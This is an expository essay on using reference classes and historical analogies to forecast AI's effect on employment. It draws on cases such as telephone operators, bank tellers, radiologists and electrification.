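The usual illustration is a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about himself. His team of academics and teachers was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to think of similar teams at the same stage. He said about 40 percent had given up, and he could not recall any that had finished in less than seven years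 or taken more than ten. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, writes that schools rarely used the curriculum, but Kahneman's own account in *McKinsey Quarterly* is that they never did.

Kahneman said the team had begun with an inside view, meaning that its members looked at their own plans and resources and imagined the steps ahead. Someone who takes the outside view ignores those details and looks at what happened to similar teams. The expert already knew the relevant numbers, yet his first guess was no better than his colleagues'. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, attributed this to a strong tendency to treat every problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

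People retell the story because the outside view turned out to be right, so it illustrates the method but does not test it. The reference class also came from one person's memory, and Green and Armstrong used the same story to argue for structured analogies.

### From a class to a forecast

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure with three steps.

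1. Choose a class of similar past cases. It must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members are comparable with the target.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class.
3. Place the target in that distribution.

Reference class forecasting was first used officially in Edinburgh in 2004, when consultants reviewed the budget for a planned tram line. Its promoters had estimated a cost of about £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies, bringing the total to £320 million. The consultants looked at how far past rail projects had exceeded their estimates, using a class of 46 projects, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). To have a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, the promoters needed to add 40 percent, for a total of £357 million. For an 80 percent chance, they needed to add 57 percent, for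 a total of £400 million.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) found in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* that Edinburgh's tram eventually exceeded its budget by 52 percent in real terms. That figure is not a strict test of the 2004 forecast, which covered one line at an early stage of planning, but it was an ordinary result for the class. Their set of 63 light rail projects included about four with overruns of 143 percent or more, and they warn against discarding such cases as outliers, which would make the next project look less risky than it is.

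The third step reintroduces judgment, because someone has to decide whether the target is better or worse than the typical member of its reference class. Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise against adjusting without objective evidence, since the adjustment can restore the optimism that using the class removed. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, which followed a real budgeting process, goes further and argues that trying to remove bias from cost estimates is futile, because bias is part of how a project becomes relevant to the people involved.

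Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky proposed a more disciplined way to combine the two views, which is to move the expert's guess toward the class average:

forecast = class average + *r* × (guess − class average).

Here *r* is the past correlation between such guesses and the outcomes, and the formula assumes that the guesses vary about as widely as the outcomes. Suppose employment fell by 10 percent on average in a class of automated occupations, and an expert guesses that it will fall by 50 percent in the target occupation. If *r* is 0.3, the forecast is −10 + 0.3 × (−40), or −22 percent. If *r* is 0, the forecast is the class average. Few employment forecasters have made enough scored forecasts for anyone to estimate their *r*.

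In structured analogies, experts list the cases they remember, and the outcome of the best match becomes the forecast. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster writes a rule for membership and includes every case that fits it, even forgotten ones. The result is a distribution of outcomes, which gives probabilities directly. This method needs more cases, however. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that 20 to 30 is usually enough to start, and an expert on technology and jobs would struggle to name that many episodes comparable to AI.

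### Accuracy in tests

Most tests of reference class forecasting concern the cost and duration of projects. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used data from real projects to compare the method with project managers' standard tools. Those included Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with random variations, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

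Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam tested the method on 52 real projects in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*. They drew on interviews with 76 project managers about what makes projects similar, sorted the projects into classes by up to six characteristics, and corrected the original forecasts by the errors typical of each class. In their preliminary results, accuracy improved by 4.30 percentage points for time and 2.58 for cost, averaged over the different numbers of characteristics. For time, the gain rose from 2.24 points with one characteristic to 6.89 with five, then fell to 6.56 with six. When they also included the spread of past errors, the correction was too large, and the forecasts were less accurate than the uncorrected ones by 6.36 points for time and 4.06 for cost.

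These are modest gains from a small sample. Even with only two levels each, five characteristics would make 32 possible classes, with fewer than two projects per class on average. Vanhoucke is an author of both studies, so they are not independent.

Prompting people to think about other cases seems to help even without a formal reference class. Flyvbjerg cites an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their ratings were 20 percent lower, though still too high. People in these studies tend to be too optimistic about their own performance or projects. Forecasters of AI's effect on jobs are predicting neither, so their errors may be smaller or in the opposite direction.

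In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) trained a program to recognize when a written explanation referred to a class of similar cases. Geopolitical forecasters who did this more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18 among 485 forecasters in a 2019 tournament and 0.32 in a tournament that ended in 2015. The larger correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between people. Forecasters who look up base rates may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the correlation.

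The organizers of the earlier tournament also randomly assigned some people to a course, never longer than an hour, that covered base rates among other topics. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 12 percent better than untrained ones, depending on the year. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from learning about base rates, because in the first year another course, on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, improved scores by 11 percent, compared with 10 percent for the course that covered base rates.

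### Which class?

The largest body of evidence on how to choose a reference class comes from company sales. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, used records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm and year, they picked firms from earlier years that were similar on one variable, such as total assets or operating margin, and used those firms' later sales growth as the forecast distribution. They tried 27 variables, required at least 20 members per class, and checked how often actual growth fell below each quantile of the forecast.

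The best reference classes grouped firms by how much their operating margin had changed over previous years. For sales growth one year ahead, the forecast probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.17 percentage points on average. Classes based on industry, which analysts commonly use, performed worst at horizons of one, three and five years and improved only at ten. Theising (2024) then combined several variables in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, which improved the results by a further 38 to 71 percent, depending on the horizon.

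This tests calibration across thousands of firms, and a forecaster who used the distribution for all firms as the forecast for each one could also do fairly well. The test therefore does not show how much a reference class narrows the forecast for a particular firm. It also covers only firms that still existed at the end of the forecast period, which was 48 percent of them after ten years. A reference class of past occupations has the same gap if statisticians have stopped counting the ones that died out.

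Theising and colleagues could tell which similarity mattered because they had over 300,000 observations and growth varied among them. Without such data, the choice of class has to be argued for. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. The logician John Venn illustrated it in the 19th century with the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman who has tuberculosis. His chance of living another ten years depends on whether we count him among Englishmen, fifty-year-olds or tuberculosis patients, and he belongs to all three groups.

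Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including those that define it as a frequency and those that treat it as a personal degree of belief. Forecasters who call their number a judgment still have to decide which past cases should inform it.

### Counting technologies

To see how much the choice matters for AI, take the technologies that people once expected to cause lasting mass unemployment, such as factory machinery, computers and industrial robots. Suppose that none of them did. The raw frequency is zero, which would make mass unemployment from AI impossible. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, avoids this. If an outcome occurred in *s* of *n* cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at

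(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The formula follows from assuming that the outcome has the same chance in every case and that, before we see any cases, every value of that chance between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely.

The rule gives 1/7, or 14 percent, for a list of five technologies and 1/22, or 4.5 percent, for a list of twenty. Both lists can describe the same history, because one person might count computers as a single technology while another counts mainframes, word processors, cash machines and the internet separately. A list of a thousand inventions would give 0.1 percent, although most of them, like the zipper, would provide little information about AI.

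The outcome is open to argument too. US unemployment stayed above 10 percent for most of the 1930s, and some people at the time blamed machines. Economists mostly blame a collapse in spending, but a forecaster who disagreed could count one case of mass unemployment instead of none. Other classes do not involve feared technologies at all:

| Class | Cases | Cases with lasting mass unemployment | Laplace's rule (%) |
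|---|---|---|---|
| Feared technologies, short list | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Feared technologies, long list | 20 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Short list, blaming machines for the 1930s | 5 | 1 | 29 |
| Long list, blaming machines for the 1930s | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| US decades from the 1900s to the 2010s, any cause | 12 | 1 | 14 |
| Working horses after the combustion engine | 1 | 1 | 67 |

Someone who thinks AI will do nearly everything workers do can reasonably say that horses are the only case of the right kind, though few people would rely on that case alone. The table also mixes time scales. The row for decades gives a chance per decade, while the rows for technologies give the chance that a technology ever has this effect. A forecast for 2035 needs a chance per decade.

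The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule gives 50 percent, which is a strange thing to believe about a new technology. A common alternative gives more initial weight to chances near 0 and 100 percent, and its formula is (*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1). If the event has never occurred, this gives 8.3 percent after five cases and 2.4 percent after twenty, so the estimate still depends on how many cases are counted.

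A reference class of "false alarms about machines and jobs" is a mistake because it would exclude any technology that had caused mass unemployment, so its base rate of mass unemployment is zero by construction. Forecasters have to define the class by what people knew before the outcome.

### Are the cases independent and alike?

Laplace's rule treats each technology as an independent draw, but many past technologies spread at the same time through the same few industrial economies, and later ones depended on earlier ones, as computers did on electricity. Employment may also have recovered each time because cheaper goods raised demand and new work appeared that machines could not do. If so, the twenty cases are mostly repeated observations of one mechanism.

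Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty technologies count as about seven, and Laplace's rule gives 11 percent instead of 4.5. With a correlation of 0.3 they count as three, and the rule gives 20 percent. At that correlation, no list of technologies, however long, could bring the figure below about 19 percent. This removes most of the advantage of the long list, but nobody can measure *ρ* in a class where the outcome never varied.

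The rule also assumes that the chance is the same in every case. Theising and colleagues state the equivalent assumption for sales, that the link between a firm's characteristics and its later growth stays similar over time. This assumption does not always hold. In the sales tests by Goodwin and colleagues, products launched after 1995 spread faster than earlier ones.

### Does AI belong with earlier technologies?

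People who would leave AI out of the class note that when machines took over physical work and later routine clerical work, displaced workers moved into jobs that required language, judgment or dealing with other people. If AI can do those tasks too, and can learn new ones as quickly as employers invent them, moving into new jobs may no longer keep total employment up. Flyvbjerg, who promotes the outside view, concedes that it is harder to choose a class for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent.

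The usual reply is that every technology looked new in its day. Newspapers in the 1940s called the first computers electronic brains. The curriculum team could surely have listed things that made its project special, and the project still took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo found that people treat every problem as unique. If so, they will feel that AI is different whether or not it is.

The reply is right that if people consider every technology unprecedented, their saying so about AI tells us nothing. But specific differences could still matter. When someone asked the expert in the story whether his team was more skilled than the earlier ones, he could not think of any advantage it had. Critics of the reference class do have a candidate for AI, which is that it might be able to do the new jobs too. Unlike AI's ability to write poems, this bears directly on why employment recovered before.

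If no technology has caused lasting mass unemployment, the reference class can't show which characteristics make it more likely. Theising and colleagues could show that operating margins predict sales growth because some firms in their data grew and others shrank.

A forecaster can at least make the disagreement explicit by giving a probability that AI belongs in the class. Suppose they put this at 80 percent and think the chance of lasting mass unemployment is 50 percent if AI does not belong. The forecast is then 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 50, or 13.6 percent, with the long list and 21.4 percent with the short list. In both cases, 10 points come from the possibility that AI does not belong in the class, whatever the base rate is. A forecaster who is almost certain that AI belongs can ignore that term, but if they doubt it, their forecast depends mostly on a number they had to make up.

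Reference classes work better for single occupations than for total employment. After machines took over part of the work, employment shrank in some occupations and grew in others, so a forecaster can look for the characteristics that went with decline. There are also hundreds of occupations to forecast, while total employment under AI is a single prediction. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions made together, even though they cannot solve it for one.

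## What happened to single occupations when their tasks were automated

When machines take over part of an occupation's work, fewer people can produce the same amount, so employment depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose 100 translators translate 1,000 pages a day, and software cuts the labor per page by 30 percent. Seventy translators can now handle the old volume. If customers order 1,200 pages, agencies need 84 translators. If orders rise 43 percent, to about 1,430 pages, agencies need all 100, and at 1,800 pages agencies need 126.

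How much sales must grow to keep everyone employed depends on how much of the work the machines do. If labor per page falls by half, sales have to double. If it falls by 80 percent, sales have to reach five times their old level. If machines do the whole job, employment falls to zero whatever happens to sales.

Sales may grow because automation makes the product cheaper, or for unrelated reasons such as rising incomes. The effect of a lower price depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If wages are the only cost and firms pass on all the savings, a 30 percent cut in labor per unit lowers the price by 30 percent, and employment grows if the elasticity is above 1. If wages are only half the cost, the price falls by 15 percent, and employment grows only if the elasticity is above about 2.2.

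### Textile and steel workers

The longest records come from manufacturing. James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) uses two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. Machines kept reducing the labor needed to make a yard of cloth or a ton of steel, yet jobs in cotton textiles and steel grew rapidly for a century or more before falling sharply as automation continued.

Bessen attributes this to a change in the elasticity of demand. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, and they bought many more when the price fell. Once they had plenty, further price cuts sold little extra cloth. The invented figures below show how repeating the same productivity improvement three times can first raise employment and then reduce it.

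| Round of automation | Labor per unit (%) | Sales (%) | Employment (%) | Jobs, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −30 | +80 | +26 | 126 |
| Second | −30 | +43 | 0 | 126 |
| Third | −30 | +10 | −23 | 97 |

Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand, and a smaller part to trade.

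His model explains the past well, but a forecaster would need to know the elasticity in advance. In the invented example, a forecaster could not tell from the first round that the third would be different. Bessen concludes that today's technologies may cause some industries to grow and others to decline, which is plausible but leaves open which industries will do which. BLS's projected growth for software developers rests on a guess of this kind.

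These data are also at the industry level, so they do not show what happened to individual workers. Bessen expects that automation may force people to make disruptive moves to new industries that require different skills.

### Telephone operators

The best evidence on individual workers is about telephone operators. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, until mechanical switches and dial telephones let customers connect calls themselves. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, but AT&T, the dominant telephone company, did not begin converting its network until around 1920. According to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price 2019), its managers valued the personal service operators gave, but changed their minds about automation when wages rose after the First World War. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940,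 and the last manual telephones disappeared in 1978.

AT&T's engineers expected automatic switching equipment to cut the number of telephone operators in large cities by up to 80 percent. But the national number rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to about 342,000 in the middle of the century, because telephone use was growing and AT&T converted its network slowly. It then fell to less than 250,000 by 1960 and 40,000 by 1984. In 2019 the telecommunications industry employed 1,460 operators.

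Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened to the women who worked as telephone operators, and to the younger women who would have become operators next, in *Answering the Call of Automation*. They used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date each city's switch to dial service. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with populations of up to 100,000 in 1920. Of these, 261 got dial service by 1940, usually with the whole city switching at once.

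To follow existing operators, they linked women in the 1920 and 1930 censuses to their records ten years later. Most women changed their names when they married, so the researchers relied on family trees that genealogists had built online. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with operators in cities that did not, and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhoods.

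After ten years, operators in the cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, about a third below the usual rate. Those over 25 when the study began were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have held. Turnover in the job was high, up to 40 percent a year, so many operators would have left within the decade anyway. With lower turnover, these average effects would probably have been larger.

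Young women who entered the labor market later seem to have done better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a city switched to dial service, eliminating nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women. (AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.) Yet Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in this group's employment rate. More of these women became secretaries, typists and restaurant workers.

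The estimated effect on employment is imprecise. The employment rate changed by an estimated +0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43, while the loss of operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.9, so the data are consistent with every lost operator job having been a job lost overall. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that they can rule out a loss that large only at just above the 10 percent significance level.

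The jobs young women took instead make the optimistic reading more likely. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points. If the women had spread out across existing occupations, the share in secretarial work would have risen by 0.18 points and the share in restaurants by 0.06, but they rose by 0.52 and 0.81. Much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as employers finding new uses for available workers. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

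They consider the case a severe test, because the switch eliminated local operators more abruptly than most occupations at risk today. But it affected only one occupation, and offices were hiring at the time. The BLS now projects that offices will employ fewer clerical workers, so they may not absorb people displaced by AI in the same way.

### Bank tellers

The optimistic story about cash machines is probably the most popular analogy for AI and jobs. Automated teller machines (ATMs) took over dispensing cash and accepting deposits, and many people expected tellers to disappear. Bessen collected figures from scattered sources and found, according to a summary on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015), that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines arrived. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, reports that the number rose from around 500,000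 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 in 2010, while banks installed about 400,000 machines.

A branch with ATMs needed fewer tellers, which made it cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. If a bank can run a branch with seven tellers instead of ten, it needs 43 percent more branches to employ the same number of tellers. The remaining tellers also spent more time selling financial products and helping customers with complicated requests.

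Banks opened more branches partly because each one was cheaper to run and partly because states and Congress relaxed limits on branch locations in the 1980s and 1990s. Some of the new branches would therefore have opened without ATMs. Bessen's explanation is reasonable, but the national totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). Customers with smartphones could deposit a check without visiting a bank. Since 2010, teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent and job postings by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The decline in teller employment is about 43 percent if we compare CCIA's figure for 2010 with the 339,200 tellers that BLS counted in 2025.

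The share of teller job losses due to branch closures depends on which estimate is right. If the number of tellers fell by 30 percent while the number of branches fell by 22 percent, tellers per branch fell by only about 10 percent, and closures account for most of the loss. If the number of tellers fell by 43 percent, tellers per branch fell by about 27 percent, and closures account for a little under half. Under either estimate, the demand for branches that had protected teller jobs fell, and jobs were lost as a result.

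In *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of teller jobs will fall a further 13 percent by 2035, to 294,500. It expects more mobile banking, fewer branches, and fewer tellers in each branch, partly because video kiosks will let a teller serve customers in several places. The decline would average about 4,500 jobs a year, compared with about 26,800 openings a year to replace people who leave. Banks could therefore make the cuts mostly by hiring less, but this would leave fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

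### Bookkeepers and spreadsheets

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Before that, changing one figure in a budget could mean recalculating a whole sheet by hand. The usual story is that spreadsheets eliminated bookkeeping jobs but created work for accountants and analysts, because managers asked for many more calculations once they could get them instantly.

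The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* reports 1,532,400 of these clerks in 2025, nearly half a century after the VisiCalc spreadsheet was released, and projects a 6 percent decline to 1,446,800 by 2035. It attributes the decline to software that lets fewer employees do the same work. The agency's *Accountants and Auditors* reports 1,579,800 of them in 2024 and projects 5 percent growth by 2034. The projections come from different annual rounds, but they show a decline in one occupation and growth in another that works with the same accounts.

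Demand may explain the difference. A company needs only one accurate set of books, however cheap bookkeeping becomes, but it may well want more advice on taxes, budgets or acquisitions. The occupations overlap, though. BLS expects the remaining clerks to do more analysis and advisory work, and some clerks become accountants after further education.

It is hard to say how many jobs the spreadsheet itself removed or created, because companies were also buying payroll and ledger software and later moved invoices and payments online. Spreadsheets also did not arrive in each city on a known date, as the dial telephone did, so nobody can compare places with and without them in the same way.

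Clerks who lost their jobs to software could not simply take the new accounting jobs, because accountants typically need a bachelor's degree and clerks only some college courses. The median accountant earned $83,680 in 2025, compared with $50,670 for the median clerk. Combining the two occupations in an analogy would hide this barrier, while using only clerks would leave out the growth in accounting jobs.

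### Radiologists after 2016

Radiologists are the only case here in which the technology is AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a Toronto conference that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He was largely right about capability. Knowable Magazine describes AI that now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, but reports that the number of radiologists is still growing.

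The sources count radiologists differently, but all show growth or project it:

- Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports on a study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* that found a 12 percent increase in practicing radiologists from 2010 to 2022, to 38,306. Relative to population, the increase was only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people.
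- The American College of Radiology reports a 17.3 percent increase from 2014 to 2023.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* counts 28,700 radiologist jobs in 2025 and projects 29,600 in 2035, an increase of 3 percent.

The BLS total is too far below the 2022 figure to be part of the same series, so the evidence of actual growth ends in 2023. Pay gives a more recent indication of demand. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts radiologists' average salary at $571,000 in 2025.

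Automation seems to have made radiologists only slightly more productive, so they are weak evidence that it increases demand for workers, though people often cite them as proof. The average radiologist read 49.1 exams a day in early 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024, according to a journal study cited by Marit Health, a company that writes about medical careers. Labor per exam therefore fell by about 0.6 percent, which would not threaten jobs even if demand hardly grew.

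This figure comes secondhand from a company blog. It is hard to reconcile with the American College of Radiology's statement that imaging volumes have grown faster than the number of radiologists, which would mean more exams per radiologist. However, the two sources cover different periods, and radiologists may have worked more days. Neither source suggests a productivity gain close to the one Hinton's forecast implied. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed by Issue Number One (2026), compared the situation to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

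Rules also slow the change. Every US state requires physicians to have a license, and many approved AI products are only for professional use, so patients can't buy a reading from the software. The number of residencies, where new specialists train, limits the supply of radiologists. Hospitals offered 1,449 radiology residencies in 2025, about a third more than in 2010. Because there is currently a shortage of radiologists, if AI reduced the need for them somewhat, the first signs might be shorter waits for results or lower pay.

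Employment of radiologists has grown, so the question of what happened to displaced workers does not apply. But the remaining work is not necessarily easier. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022, and the American College of Radiology suggests burnout as a possible reason.

Hinton's forecast about jobs was wrong, at least over ten years. The case is better evidence that AI can do well in tests years before it raises productivity at work than of what happens once productivity rises. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) reports a projection of 47,119 radiologists in 2055, up from 37,482 enrolled in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, in 2023. The projection assumes that the number of residency places stops increasing after 2024. It could still be far too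 high if the time needed for each scan falls sharply.

### The year in which the story stops

A forecaster who looked up bank tellers in 2005 would have found that their number had stayed stable or risen slightly through decades of automation. By 2025, it was about a third lower than in the 1980s. In August 2026, an article in Fortune (2026) still used tellers to explain why AI may not eliminate occupations, with employment figures that stop in 2010.

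The article claims specifically that a mid-career teller in the 1980s had little to fear from the ATM. That is fair, because a teller aged 40 in 1985 would have turned 65 in 2010. But someone who became a teller at 25 in 2005, perhaps reassured by the same history, had seen a large part of the occupation disappear by age 45 in 2025.

The number of telephone operators nearly doubled between 1920 and the middle of the century, then fell to less than a quarter of its 1920 level by 1984. Even experts can misjudge a decline that is already under way. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker wrote that the relative decline of operators might be nearly over, because no machine in the foreseeable future could handle the variety of calls that remained. AT&T installed its first permanent electronic switching system the next year.

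A forecast for 2035 covers the first 13 years after ChatGPT. The matching period for ATMs, counting from when they became common in the 1980s, ends in the 1990s, when teller employment was still holding up. By that comparison, the early teller figures are more relevant than the most recent ones. But calendar years may be a poor way to compare the two technologies. AI has reached more than a billion users in four years, and by 2035 it could develop and spread as much as cash machines and smartphones did over several decades.

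An administrator using structured analogies could partly address this by asking experts for each case's outcome at several dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years after adoption began, before anyone picks which date to use. Otherwise, two experts can give a case the same similarity rating but correctly report opposite outcomes because they looked at different dates.

The date at which employment is measured matters especially for AI because its abilities keep expanding. Bank teller employment held up after cash machines arrived, then fell when smartphones made many visits to the bank unnecessary. AI could have both effects on an occupation, first automating some of its tasks without reducing employment and later reducing the need for its workers.

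### How AI compares with each case

Besides demand for the product, these cases differ in how much of the job machines could do and whether rules required a person. Dial switching did nearly all of a local operator's work, and no rule required an operator. ATMs did only part of a teller's work, so the rest had time to grow. A radiologist's job has many parts, and the law requires a licensed physician.

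These five occupations are also not a representative sample. People write about tellers and radiologists because the outcome surprised them, and they rarely write about occupations that shrank as expected. The cases can suggest what to look for in an occupation exposed to AI, but the share of them that grew is not a useful base rate.

| Case | What happened to employment | How AI resembles it | How AI differs |
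|---|---|---|---|
| Textile and steel workers | Grew for a century or more, then fell sharply | Lower costs may greatly raise sales of some products, such as software | AI is spreading over years, so demand may have less time to grow before machines do most of the work |
| Telephone operators | 178,000 in 1920, about 342,000 around 1950, 40,000 in 1984 | It could do nearly all of some narrow jobs, and openings for young workers may go first | It affects many occupations at once, including the office jobs that absorbed would-be operators |
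| Bank tellers | About 500,000 in the 1980s, nearly 600,000 in 2010, 339,200 in 2025 | It often takes over the routine part of a job first | Its abilities keep expanding, while an ATM did a few fixed tasks |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,532,400 in 2025, with a projected 6 percent fall by 2035 | It is office software that makes calculation and record-keeping cheaper | It can also do some of the analysis that accountants sell |
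| Radiologists | Up 12 percent from 2010 to 2022, with a projected 3 percent rise from 2025 to 2035 | The technology is AI, and its test results ran ahead of its effect on productivity | Most occupations exposed to AI have no licensing rule or limit on training places to protect them |

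## Electricity, computers and other economy-wide comparisons

Workers in a shrinking occupation can look for jobs in others. Total employment depends on whether those jobs exist, so people who forecast it usually compare AI with changes that affected the whole economy. Economists call steam power, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, argue that AI could be another, and that if it is, its effects on work would take decades to play out.

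### Four tests for an analogy

People often point out that farming once employed 40 percent of Americans and now employs 2 percent, yet most adults have jobs. Whether this comparison is informative about AI depends on four questions.

- Did it affect jobs in the same way? AI does tasks inside existing jobs. A change that made customers switch to foreign producers, for example, works differently.
- Did it spread at a similar speed, and to a similar share of workers?
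- Do we know the outcome, and can we separate it from wars, depressions and other events of the time?
- Did displaced workers, or their children, find new work that people did better than the machines?

A case that fails one test can still be useful for another part of a forecast. For instance, electrification may help us estimate how long firms take to reorganize, even if it is little help in predicting which jobs will remain.

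### Britain from the 1760s to the 1850s

Before James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in the 1760s, spinning was a major source of income for poor families, and most spinners were women working at home. The historian Benjamin Schneider estimates that hand spinning employed up to 8 percent of the British population around 1770. Machines destroyed this work over the next few decades, and Schneider finds that the resulting unemployment lasted into the 1830s in some places.

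Cheap yarn created work for handloom weavers until factories installed power looms. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833. The number of cotton handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to about 40,000 in 1850. Robusto (2025) notes that weavers' wages dropped sharply and stayed low for at least half a century, in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

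Total employment in Britain grew along with the population, but most workers gained little for a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose 46 percent (0.6 percent a year) while real wages rose 12 percent (0.2 percent a year). Besides machines, fast population growth and the wars with France, which lasted much of the period, contributed to this. Nobody measured national unemployment, so the effect on employment is only partly known.

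The mechanization of textile work resembles AI in that machines took over the tasks of skilled workers. It also created new work, but factories often hired women and children instead of the displaced weavers. A forecast of only the number of jobs would have missed most of the harm. A forecaster who assumes that no past technology caused lasting unemployment also has to explain why hand spinning doesn't count.

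### Farms and factories

American farmers began threshing grain with steam engines in the 1860s, which made threshing more than a hundred times as productive, according to Deming and colleagues. But they could not mechanize most other farm work until tractors with combustion engines became common after the late 1910s. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* cites White House figures showing that farming employed 41 percent of workers in 1900, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 2 percent in 2000. Farm output kept growing, but demand did not grow fast enough to keep farmers employed, because people eat only so much.

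Factories, offices and services created more jobs than farming lost. The same engines that displaced farmworkers also made factories more productive. But census shares do not follow individuals, so they don't show how people who left farming fared. Quartz writes that displaced workers "and their descendants" moved into other work, and when an occupation declines over 70 years, much of the adjustment comes from children who never enter it. Families also often had to move to a city, a burden that Deming and colleagues say their measure of change leaves out.

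Electricity spread through factories faster than tractors did through farms. Its share of power in American manufacturing rose from 10 percent in 1900 to 80 percent in 1930, but more than 20 years passed between Thomas Edison's 1879 light bulb and widespread factory use. Steam-powered factories had to cluster their machines around heavy central driveshafts, so replacing the steam engine with an electric motor gained them little. The large gains came when owners spread machines out along a production line, which meant rebuilding the factory.

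The share of Americans in blue-collar jobs stayed near 40 percent from 1880 to 1960, so electrification did not reduce factory work overall. Quartz also cites a study of Sweden in the early 20th century, which found that new jobs appeared for people with only a primary education and that there were no mass layoffs. There is no comparable count of displaced American workers, and the Depression began as electrification was nearing completion, which makes its effect on jobs harder to isolate. The mechanism is also a poor match for AI, because electric motors changed how machines were powered, but people still had to run them.

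### Computers and the internet

Computers are the closest of these cases to AI, because they also took over office work. IBM released its personal computer in 1981, and by 1993 almost half of American workers used a keyboard at work. Deming and colleagues found that secretaries, typists and similar front-office workers fell from 5.8 percent of all jobs in 1990 to 2.2 percent in 2024, and back-office clerks fell from 2 percent to 1.1 percent.

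Total employment grew, mostly in better-paid work. Between 2013 and 2023 the United States added four million management jobs and 3.5 million business and financial jobs. About two-thirds of workers in those occupations have a four-year degree, compared with less than a third of sales and office support workers, so many secretaries could not have moved into them directly. Some of the growth may also come from changes of title, as when a firm starts calling an office supervisor a manager.

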